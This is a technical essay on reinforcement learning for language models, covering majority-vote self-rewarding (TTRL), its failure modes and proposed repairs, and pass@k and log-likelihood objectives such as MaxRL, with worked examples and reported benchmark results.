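Suppose a model is trained on two questions. On the first, the correct answer has probability 0.45 and no wrong answer has more than 0.05. On the second, the correct answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.45, and the rest is spread over other answers. A vote over many samples picks the most common answer, which is correct for the first question and wrong for the second. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer to 1, so the pass rate goes from 0.45 to 1 on the first question and from 0.30 to 0 on the second. Average accuracy rises from 0.375 to 0.5, even though the model can no longer solve the second question.

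On the second question, the correct answer can still win the vote by chance, about 7% of the time with 64 responses and about 24% with eight. Each update that favours the wrong answer makes this less likely. If all the unrewarded answers shrink in proportion, as they do under the replicator equation, the correct answer's share of responses falls to 5.5% by the time the wrong answer's share reaches 90%.

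Average accuracy doesn't have to rise, either. It ends up equal to the share of questions on which the correct answer was the most frequent one at the start. With these pass rates, it improves only if more than 35% of the questions are of the first kind. With one such question for every three of the second kind, it would fall from 0.34 to 0.25.

So agreement tracks correctness on a question if the correct answer is the most frequent one, even without more than half the votes, as in the earlier voting example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse questions with only two possible answers, where the threshold is a pass rate of one half. They separate two sources of wrong labels. One is an unlucky vote, which becomes exponentially less likely as the number of responses grows. The other is a model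 whose most probable answer is wrong, in which case more responses make a wrong label more likely. With 65 responses, the label is wrong about 5% of the time at a pass rate of 0.6 and about 95% of the time at 0.4. Both cases produce a split of roughly 60 to 40, so nobody can tell them apart from the votes alone.

### The gains of 2025

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless got very good results. The table gives single-sample accuracy before and after training, including on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

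| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Most of this gain could come from the model learning to repeat its own majority vote. On AIME 2024, the initial majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 37% of the questions. A model that always gave those answers would have gone from 12.9% to 37%, most of the way to 40.2%.

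But repeating the initial vote can't explain all of the improvement. On the AMC questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial vote over 16 samples. Training on one question in isolation only strengthens the answer already ahead, so what the model learned on some questions must have changed its votes on others. Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others, and on MATH-500 the learning curve came close to that of a model trained with the correct answers to the same questions.

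Zuo and colleagues also attribute the success of training on AIME, where most of the labels are wrong, to what they call a "lucky hit". When the label is wrong, a response with a different wrong answer doesn't match it and gets 0, which is the correct reward. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the labels were.

The 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because it consists largely of zeros for wrong answers. The update on a given question depends on which responses get the ones. The base model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. If an answer with that share is wrong, GRPO gives each response that contains it an advantage of +2.24 and each correct response −0.45. The update then moves probability from the correct answer to a wrong one, even though more than 80% of the rewards can be right. Scattered errors may also help,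 since they let a correct answer win the vote with fewer responses.

Some of the gain probably comes from learning to finish responses, which has little to do with mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, its starting accuracy was 25.9% on the easiest level and 22.3% on the hardest. If difficulty were holding the model back, the gap would be much larger. Its responses to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so many of them may have run out of room before giving an answer. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and accuracy rose to 71.2%, compared with only 39.2% on the hardest level. Rewarding agreement also teaches a model to finish, because a response without an answer can't match the vote.

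### Longer runs and larger question sets

These runs used at most 500 questions each. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether the method still works on a large training set. Their theory starts from the reward for agreement with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and treats the current model as the reference. If the majority answer now has probability $p$, the best possible next model gives it

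$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 45% would rise to 69%, then 86%, then 94%. In the limit, the model gives only the initial majority answer, and the responses that lead to it keep their relative proportions. He, Zuo and colleagues call this sharpening.

The theorem states that convergence is geometric. That requires each update to reach $p^*$, but the paper acknowledges that a real update covers only part of the distance. The stated premise that $p$ rises at every step would also allow $p$ to level off below 1. The theorem also assumes that the majority answer never changes. If that were true on every question, no model could beat its initial majority vote, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model did so on AMC. The theorem describes only the effect of the reward on a single question and leaves out the effect of the other questions.

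The main experiment compared two training runs of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, one rewarded using the model's own votes and the other using the correct answers. At first, the voting run matched or beat the other on three competition sets. Later, its accuracy fell while agreement among its answers kept rising. Other experiments varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses for five rewards of this kind. Performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and even the most stable runs collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

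Whether training collapsed depended on the number of questions. Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 questions but collapsed on 512 or more. When He, Zuo and colleagues repeated some of the runs with three random seeds, the 512-question run collapsed every time and the 32-question run never did. They suggest that a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally, and found that the 512-question run moved the model about twice as far from its starting distribution. GRPO may also contribute, because it makes no update on a question once all the samples agree. A run on 32 questions therefore soon has almost nothing left to reinforce. With thousands of questions, there are always some on which the samples disagree, and the run can always increase the reward by making the model's answers depend less on the question.

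The starting model also affects how soon the rewards collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues trained seven base models on their own votes and recorded the collapse step, when fewer than 1% of the rewards were still correct. OLMo-2 7B collapsed after 34 steps, Llama-3.1-8B after 40 and Qwen3-8B-Base after 383. Models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary RLVR with an answer key, with gains on AIME 2024 ranging from 0.4 points for OLMo to 17.1 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers propose using the collapse step to choose which model to train, since finding it requires no correct answers and took less than a fifth of the tokens of a full run. Only seven models were tested and five are from the Qwen family, so the correlation could partly reflect differences between families.

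### Questions won and lost along the way

He, Zuo and colleagues also trained a separate copy of a model on each of 25 problems, using a reward for low entropy instead of one based on votes. In 22 cases, training only made the model more likely to give the answer it already favoured, whether right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked every question through ordinary TTRL runs on three models and two benchmarks. Of the questions, 44.5% were solvable before training and stayed so. Another 21.6% were solvable at first but lost accuracy, 31 times the 0.7% that were newly learned.

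Most of the damage came from the weakest model, as the shares on MATH-500 show:

| Model | Corrupted | Newly learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The two categories are also asymmetric. A question counts as "learned" if the model goes from being unable to solve it to solving it. The first question in the example above, which goes from 45% to 100%, would presumably count as solvable all along, even though its accuracy more than doubles.

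The Llama figures also conflict with each other. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy on the corrupted questions fell by 63 percentage points on average. If 53.8% of the questions were corrupted, overall accuracy should have dropped by about 34 points, but their results table shows it rising from 43.9% to 52.1%. The other questions can't explain the difference, since accuracy on nearly all of them fell slightly or stayed the same. Perhaps the two sets of figures come from different points in the run. Corruption on the weak model is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

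On the Llama questions that ended up wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none in the last third of training. Many of these questions therefore began without a wrong answer firmly ahead, unlike the second question in the example. Their majority answer kept changing for a while and then settled on a wrong one. Lin and colleagues track this with the flip rate, which is how often a question's majority answer changes from one step to the next. The flip rate peaks early, then falls before accuracy does, and questions that go wrong seldom recover afterwards. Lin and colleagues call the early period the extinction window.

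### Confidence, entropy and rewards with no connection to the answer

Some related methods reward a response for the model's own certainty instead of counting votes, using measures such as high token probabilities or low entropy in the next-token distributions. These rewards also strengthen whatever the model already favours, and they introduce additional problems. He, Zuo and colleagues found that rewarding raw probability tends to make responses very short, since long responses are less probable. Rewarding low entropy often led models to pad their responses with repeated tokens, which are easy to predict and so lower the average entropy.

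*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) compares TTRL with Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.5% to 28.9% with Intuitor and to 37.0% with TTRL. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 47.6% to 52.1% with Intuitor and to 58.2% with TTRL.

Training can even help when the reward is wrong or meaningless. He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on its votes for 32 problems where the initial vote was almost always wrong, and accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose. The best-known case is a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues, in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but helped Llama and OLMo models little or not at all. A random reward contains no information about the answer, so training must have brought out habits the Qwen model already had. Other researchers suspect that some of the Qwen results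 reflect benchmark questions in the model's original training data. So a gain on a Qwen model doesn't by itself show that the votes were good labels. TTRL's gains on Llama-3.1-8B, which were smaller but still 15 points on MATH-500, are better evidence.

### Repairs, tried on the second question

Most proposed repairs change how the votes become rewards. The second question, with 0.45 for a wrong answer and 0.30 for the correct one, is a useful test of each repair.

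Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single label with the whole answer distribution. Each response earns roughly its answer's share of the votes, with more weight for answers the model reached with low uncertainty. Rarer answers with low uncertainty also get a bonus, but the method drops the rarest answers. The correct answer on the second question now gets some reward instead of none. However, when both answers have the same uncertainty, the bonus can't outweigh the difference in vote share, so the correct answer earns more than the wrong one only if the model reached it with less uncertainty.

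Confidence-weighted labels depend on the same thing. *Beyond Majority Voting* proposes a method called SCOPE, which gives a vote more weight if the model was confident at each step of the response. SCOPE also divides the responses into subgroups and chooses a separate label for each, so several answers can earn a reward. On the second question, the correct answer would overtake the wrong one only if the model were more than 1.5 times as confident in the correct responses as in the wrong ones.

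Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What If Consensus Lies?* that GRPO makes weak majorities especially dangerous, because if only a tenth of the responses match the label, each of them gets an advantage of +3. Their method, SCRL, labels an answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 points. It also uses negative labels to penalise answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and above-average uncertainty. These rules should prevent many errors on questions with scattered answers. But on the second question, the wrong answer has 45% of the votes and a lead of 15 points, so SCRL would still label it as correct.

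Self-Harmony gets new information by having the model rephrase each question and answer both versions. It then picks the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares. Suppose that rewording the second question leaves the correct answer at 0.30 but reduces the wrong one from 0.45 to 0.20. The wrong answer still has the higher ordinary average, 0.325 to 0.30, but the correct answer has the higher harmonic mean, 0.30 to 0.277, because a low share on either version pulls the harmonic mean down more. If the error doesn't depend on the wording, as with a model that always leaves out the last prime, the wrong answer still wins.

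Several methods mainly address votes that go wrong by chance. In *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept one response fixed and redrew the 15 others in its group 100 times. The same correct response sometimes got a positive advantage and sometimes a negative one, which never happened when rewards came from an answer key. Their method averages the advantage over many possible groups. The method in the 2026 study of two-answer questions makes more conservative updates on questions where agreement is low, and it matched or beat the strongest competitor in 24 of 30 comparisons. Neither method can help when the wrong answer would win most of the redrawn votes, and the second study states that it does not try to correct that error.

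Lin and colleagues' repair, TTRL-Guard, is designed to intervene before the model settles on a wrong answer. While a question's flip rate is high, the method reduces the reward for matching the label and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. If the votes on a contested question later become one-sided, the method skips many of the updates on that question. On the second question, the correct answer has enough votes to qualify for the small reward, but it receives the reward only if the leading answer changes often enough.

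The table compares each repair with TTRL in the same set of experiments. Averages are over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Repair | Model | Test | TTRL | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole distribution | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 19.8 |
| Whole distribution | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| Confidence weights (SCOPE) | Qwen3-8B | Average | 58.2 | 62.2 |
| Negative labels (SCRL) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 16.8 | 26.9 |
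| Negative labels (SCRL) | Qwen2.5-3B | AIME 2025 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Rewordings (Co-Rewarding-I) | Qwen3-8B | Average | 58.2 | 52.5 |
| Flip rate (TTRL-Guard) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Self-verification (CoVerRL) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average | 42.3 | 43.3 |

On AIME, four points is little more than one question. The gains also vary between studies. When Lin and colleagues ran SCOPE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored 42.0%, slightly below TTRL, though it was the best method on their Llama model. SCRL's largest gain came on Minerva, where TTRL peaked at 14.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B before getting much worse, and SCRL reached 41.6%. With Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL did worse than TTRL on the same questions. Co-Rewarding-I, which like Self-Harmony uses agreement across rewordings, beat TTRL by three points on AMC but lost by 19 on AIME 2024. TTRL-Guard's clearest effect was on corruption,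 since it cut the share of corrupted questions on the Llama model from 60.2% to 28.0%. (That starting figure is higher than the 53.8% that Lin and colleagues give elsewhere.)

### Checking instead of voting

A model can also judge its own answers one at a time. This works best where checking is much easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, so checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. He, Zuo and colleagues had two small Qwen3 models write solutions and then check them, and used the verdicts as rewards. The share of correct verdicts fell around step 200, as the models began writing solutions that exploited the checks, but then recovered and stayed above one half. The accuracy of the solutions kept rising, and both models ended well ahead of versions trained on an entropy reward. Models already trained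 to follow instructions checked more reliably.

This could correct the reward on the second question, because a check doesn't depend on how many responses gave the same answer. But the model is checking its own work, so if it leaves out the last prime when it adds, it may well leave it out again when it checks. The small gain for CoVerRL in the table suggests that self-verification is harder in competition mathematics than in Countdown. An outside tool doesn't share the model's tendency to make the same mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and so gains votes from round to round, and uses a tool's check to correct the vote. A tool that can run a calculation is close to the checkers used in ordinary RLVR.

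### The model's probabilities with a reference answer

Conditional Expectation Reward (CER), which Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) propose in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, uses both the model's own probabilities and a reference answer. It is for questions whose answers can take many forms. For example, if the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", an exact-match checker gives 0 to "Quantum physics is not deterministic".

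CER measures how probable the reference answer $a^*$ is after the kinds of working that lead to the given answer $a$. With sampled solutions $s_1,\dots,s_M$, each cut off before its final answer, the reward is

$$\rho(a,a^*) = \frac{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid s_j)}{\sum_j \pi_\theta(a \mid s_j)}.$$

Because of the division, an answer is not rewarded simply for being common. On the second question, the popular wrong answer would get a high reward only if the reasoning that led to it also made the correct answer likely.

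Xiao and colleagues give the example of counting the multiples of 7 below 1,000 that end in 3, where the reference answer is 14. In one training group, 14 earned a reward of 0.752, 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned 0.00004. The answer 13 probably earned partial credit because the working that led to it was similar to the working that led to 14, so the model still assigned 14 a fair probability after that working. Xiao and colleagues instead attribute the partial credit to 13 being numerically close to 14, but the formula doesn't include numerical distance.

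They also prove that the average CER over a model's answers equals its pass rate under exact matching. Equal averages don't guarantee equal updates, and a wrong answer can even earn more than a right one. Suppose the model writes one of two solutions, equally often:

| Final answer | Probability after solution 1 | Probability after solution 2 | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (correct) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
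| 13 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 94 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The pass rate and the average reward are both 0.4. But the answer 13 gets a higher reward than 14, because 13 comes only after the better solution, while 14 sometimes comes after the worse one. This can happen only when the working doesn't determine the final answer. In mathematics the last line of working usually does, and CER is then almost the same as exact matching.

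Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and, in a separate run, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They tested both models on four mathematics sets and two general ones. After the general training, average accuracy was 46.5% with exact matching, 47.6% with a hand-written rule-based checker and 48.7% with CER. After the mathematics training, it was 40.5% with exact matching, 47.7% with the rules and 47.6% with CER. Averaging the CER and rule-based rewards gave the highest accuracy in both runs, 49.0% and 48.2% respectively. On the general questions, CER took 67 hours of computing, compared with 55 for the rules.

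## Replacing the mean with pass@k or log-likelihood

Even with a perfect answer key, the mean reward rises by the same amount when one question's pass rate goes from 1% to 2% as when another's goes from 90% to 91%. But if someone can draw eight samples and check them all, the first change nearly doubles the chance that at least one is correct, from 7.7% to 14.9%, while the second leaves it at almost 100%. To weight such improvements differently, several methods still check answers against the key but average a different function of the pass rate.

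### Which questions pass@8 stresses

If users will check eight samples, average pass@8 is an obvious objective. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

In the earlier notation, the weight on each question is $w(p) = k(1-p)^{k-1}$. The factor $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the probability that the other $k-1$ samples all fail, the only case where one more success changes the outcome.

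With $k=8$, the weight is above the plain mean's 1 only for pass rates below 26%. A question's total influence is this weight multiplied by the slope of its pass rate. With one right and one wrong response, the slope is $p(1-p)$, so the total influence is $8p(1-p)^8$. This peaks at a pass rate of one in nine, compared with one in two under the plain mean. A question that the model solves half the time already has a pass@8 of 99.6%, so training can barely raise it.

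### From pass@k to log-likelihood

Why eight samples and not eighty? MaxRL, the method that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces, avoids the choice by combining every value of $k$. It borrows its objective from supervised learning, which usually trains a classifier to maximise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. The counterpart here is the logarithm of the pass rate, which expands into a series:

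$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Each $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ samples all fail. Differentiating term by term gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = \big[1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots\big]\nabla_\theta p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a harmonic mixture of pass@k gradients. The plain mean keeps only the first term. At a pass rate of 90%, the bracket is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + ..., which adds up to about 1.11, so the first term makes up most of the total. At 10%, the terms shrink slowly and add up to 10, so the plain mean drops nine tenths of the total.

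| Weight at a pass rate of | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 10.1 | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Pass@8 | 7.46 | 3.83 | 0.06 | 0.0000008 |
| Log-likelihood | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

The ratios within a row matter more than the sizes of the values, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole row. GRPO gives the same weight to a question the model answers correctly 10% of the time as to one it answers correctly 90% of the time. Log-likelihood gives the harder question 9 times the weight of the easier one, and pass@8 gives it almost five million times the weight.

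### Dividing by the number of correct samples

MaxRL changes only one line of the usual training program. The plain policy gradient adds up the gradient terms from the correct samples and divides by the number of samples, $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of *correct* samples, $K$, and makes no update if $K$ is zero. In the prime-number example, where two of eight samples are correct, dividing by 2 instead of 8 makes the update four times as large.

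The proof that this works takes two steps. When a group contains at least one correct sample, its correct samples are random draws from the model's correct responses, and the average push from such draws is exactly $\nabla \log p$. A group contains a correct sample with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so the average update is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p,$$

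which is the first $N$ terms of the series. Under the plain mean, drawing more samples gives a less noisy estimate of the same objective. Under MaxRL it changes the objective, from the plain mean at $N=1$ toward log-likelihood as $N$ grows. With eight samples, a question at 1% has a weight of 7.7, which is still a long way from 100.

The version used in practice also subtracts a baseline, so each sample's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by that mean. GRPO divides by the standard deviation instead. This version also skips groups with no correct sample, which removes one term of the series because the baseline's contribution to the gradient averages to zero over all groups but not over the groups that remain.

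### How MaxRL performed

The researchers first trained an image classifier from scratch on ImageNet by sampling labels and rewarding the correct ones. On this task, they could also train on log-likelihood directly. An untrained classifier picks the correct label about once in a thousand tries. The plain policy gradient made no real progress from that starting point, while MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training once it had about 1,000 samples per image.

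Two further tests used small language models. In one, a transformer with 3 million parameters learned to navigate mazes drawn from a set of a million. In the other, SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, trained on the GSM8K word problems for up to 50 passes. Both models were also trained directly on pass@16.

| Task | Trained with | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | GRPO | 39.6 | 41.3 | 42.4 |
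| Mazes | Pass@16 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| Mazes | MaxRL | 84.4 | 92.2 | 94.0 |
| GSM8K | GRPO | 29.3 | 40.1 | 45.8 |
| GSM8K | Pass@16 | 30.7 | 53.6 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K | MaxRL | 33.2 | 60.3 | 75.0 |

On GSM8K, MaxRL improved more slowly than GRPO at first. GRPO reached its best single-sample accuracy after about 10 passes through the questions, and MaxRL overtook it after about 30.

Oddly, training on pass@16 was not the best way to raise pass@16. In the maze experiment, the score of the model trained on pass@16 hardly rose with more samples, which means that it solved most test mazes either nearly every time or almost never. This is even more surprising, because pass@16 gives almost no credit for raising a pass rate from 50% to 100%, so one might expect the model to stop at middling pass rates. The shape of an objective evidently doesn't determine how a model will behave on new questions.

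A larger test used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO. At large $k$, GRPO showed the familiar loss of coverage, while MaxRL improved on the base model's pass@k in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

The headline gain of up to 20 times is in the number of samples needed to reach a given pass@k. The GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as the MaxRL models on these benchmarks, and up to 20.5 times as many on four others. But this saving requires a perfect checker to pick out the correct sample.

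The gains were smaller with majority voting, which needs no checker. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the majority vote was right on 74.0% of MATH-500 problems under MaxRL and 72.4% under GRPO. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, it was right on 14.0% under MaxRL and 7.0% under GRPO. So in these runs, wider coverage did not reduce agreement on correct answers.

The comparison calls for caution because larger weights also produce larger updates. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) points out that when objectives are compared at the same learning rate, one can therefore look better just because it takes bigger steps. The language-model runs did use the same learning rate for every method, but the optimizers usually used for such models cancel much of the difference in scale.

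GRPO doesn't always do so badly on coverage. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that in one run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GRPO raised pass@32 over five benchmarks from 62.7% to 69.4%. The base model might still have caught up with more samples, but the trained model was better for someone drawing 32.

### Rewarding a group for one success

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin et al., 2025) builds pass@k into GRPO more literally. Its first version splits a question's samples into groups of $k$ and gives a group a reward of 1 if any sample in it is correct. Every sample then receives its group's advantage, so wrong samples get credit when they share a group with a correct one.

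Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization (RSPO), another 2025 method for training on pass@k, mainly targets this "hitchhiking." ("Risk-seeking" means that the objective favors the best of several attempts over a reliable average.) RSPO avoids hitchhiking by using a formula for the probability that a given response would be the best of $k$.

Chen and colleagues' final version averages over every possible group of $k$, which also has a formula. If $K$ of $N$ samples are correct, the share of groups with no correct sample is

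$$F = \binom{N-K}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Each correct sample then gets an advantage of $\sqrt{F/(1-F)}$, and each wrong one gets $-K/(N-K)$ times that amount. Wrong samples no longer get credit from correct ones drawn with them. To test whether that credit had been useful in itself, Chen and colleagues also gave a reward of 1 to between 10% and 50% of the wrong samples in ordinary training. Accuracy fell, and fell further when they rewarded more wrong samples.

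They tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, and on two benchmarks of questions with images. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | Seed1.5-VL-Small, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 | 62.9 / 76.4 |
| Pass@1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 63.7 / 78.9 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 63.0 / 80.0 |
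| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained most, and much of its gain came from cryptography puzzles. It scored 1.2% on them after ordinary training, 14.0% after pass@k training and 96.9% after both. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 95.8% on the same puzzles with ordinary training alone. The smaller model seems to have been able to learn these puzzles, but to have made little progress without the extra weight that pass@k training puts on hard questions. For the other two models, pass@k training alone gave slightly lower single-sample accuracy than ordinary training.

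Chen and colleagues also tried a mixture that uses mainly the ordinary advantage on hard questions and mainly the pass@k advantage on easy ones. It beat pure pass@k training on both measures. The benefit may therefore come more from reducing the weight on questions the model has nearly mastered than from increasing it on the rest.

### Nothing changes within a question

All these methods change how much a question counts. None of them changes which correct samples count on that question. This table gives the advantage of each correct sample in a group of eight:

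| Correct samples | Plain mean | GRPO | Pass@4 training | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 0.52 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.14 |

In every cell, the correct samples share one advantage, the wrong samples share another, and the eight advantages sum to zero. Within a row, the methods therefore differ only by a factor that scales the whole group's update. If one of two correct samples took a common path and the other a rare one, both get an advantage of 0.52 under pass@4 training and 3.00 under MaxRL.

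The same holds for the exact gradients, since $w(p)$ is a scalar. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that the pass@k gradient on any one question is a non-negative multiple of the ordinary one. In the earlier softmax example, where the rare correct path starts at 1%, training on any of these objectives therefore takes the model through the same states as training on the plain mean, as GRPO does.

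Pass@8 does stop the model earlier along that route. Its weight is only 0.0001 at a pass rate of 80%, so training practically stops around there, with the rare path at about 0.84%. The rare path survives only because training stops while one sample in five is still wrong. Log-likelihood doesn't protect the rare path in this way, because its weight never falls below 1.

Chen and colleagues argue that a pass@k reward will lead a smart policy to produce $k$ *different* candidate solutions. This doesn't directly follow for a single question, because pass@k depends only on the pass rate, not on how many correct methods the model uses. Protecting a rare correct path requires a reward that distinguishes between correct samples.

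### When many questions share one choice

Variety does pay when the model can't tell which method a question needs. Recall the model that uses one method with probability $w$ on every question and another method otherwise. The first is right only on bare decimal comparisons, which make up nine questions in ten, and the second only on the questions with sums. Each objective has its own best value of $w$:

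| Objective | Use of the common method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Log-likelihood | 90% | 82% | 95.7% |
| Pass@8 | 58% | 56% | 99.8% |

Log-likelihood trains the model to use each method in proportion to how often it is right, and pass@8 trains it to use them almost equally. Bu and colleagues' theorem covers this situation, where the policy can't see what makes an instance different. A concave function of the pass rate addresses their objection in this case, because a model that never uses the second method fails on every question with sums.

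But variety makes any single answer less likely to be correct. In this example, going from the plain mean to pass@8 lowers single-sample accuracy from 90% to 56%. A model that learned to recognise plus signs would score 100% on every measure, so the tradeoff exists only while the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart.

### The price in single-sample accuracy

Barakat and colleagues show that this kind of conflict between questions is the only way for a small pass@k update to lower pass@1. If the two gradients agree in direction on every question, the harm must come from adding the questions together. Let $J_1$ be the mean reward and $J_k$ the average pass@k, and define a question's agreement as

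$$a(x) = \nabla p(x) \cdot \nabla J_1.$$

This is positive if improving question $x$ also tends to improve average accuracy, and negative if it tends to lower it. The relation between the two objectives is then

$$\nabla J_k \cdot \nabla J_1 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,k(1-p(x))^{k-1}\,a(x)\,\big].$$

The unweighted average of $a(x)$ can't be negative, because it equals the squared length of $\nabla J_1$. But the weighted average can be, because a few hard questions with negative agreement can outweigh all the rest. In the decimals model at $w = 0.9$, using the common method more would raise average accuracy. But the questions with sums have a pass rate of 10% and a weight of 3.83, while the bare comparisons have a pass rate of 90% and almost no weight. A pass@8 update therefore makes the model use the common method less, which lowers pass@1.

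To test this, Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8, in five runs of 500 steps with 2,000 problems each. On 500 held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when they conflict, fell from +0.03 to −0.25. The comparison is with the starting model, not with a matching run on the mean reward, so other parts of the training recipe might have caused some of the drop in pass@1, although the negative cosine suggests that the objective contributed.

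Different starting points probably explain much of why pass@16 training raised single-sample accuracy well above GRPO's on the mazes. Barakat and colleagues' model already gave correct answers in 70% of samples, and pass@8 gives almost no weight to keeping those answers correct. A model that fails most questions has few correct answers to lose, and its improvements on hard questions also raise pass@1. This explanation also fits the best recipe in Chen and colleagues' table, which trains on pass@k first and then on pass@1.

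Barakat and colleagues list several reasons deployed systems depend on pass@1. Drawing many samples takes time and money, many questions have no reliable checker, and a system that usually retries may still need a good first answer to fall back on.

### Large updates from few successes

Emphasising hard questions also means relying on very few correct samples. Zheng analyses weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$, which include the plain mean at $\gamma=0$ and log-likelihood at $\gamma=1$. He writes each group's update as the average push from its correct samples, multiplied by a scale that depends on how many there are. Under the plain mean, a group with $K$ correct samples out of $N$ has a scale of $K/N$, so one correct sample in eight gives 1/8. Under MaxRL the scale is always 1, and with $\gamma$ above 1 it is largest for the groups with the fewest correct samples.

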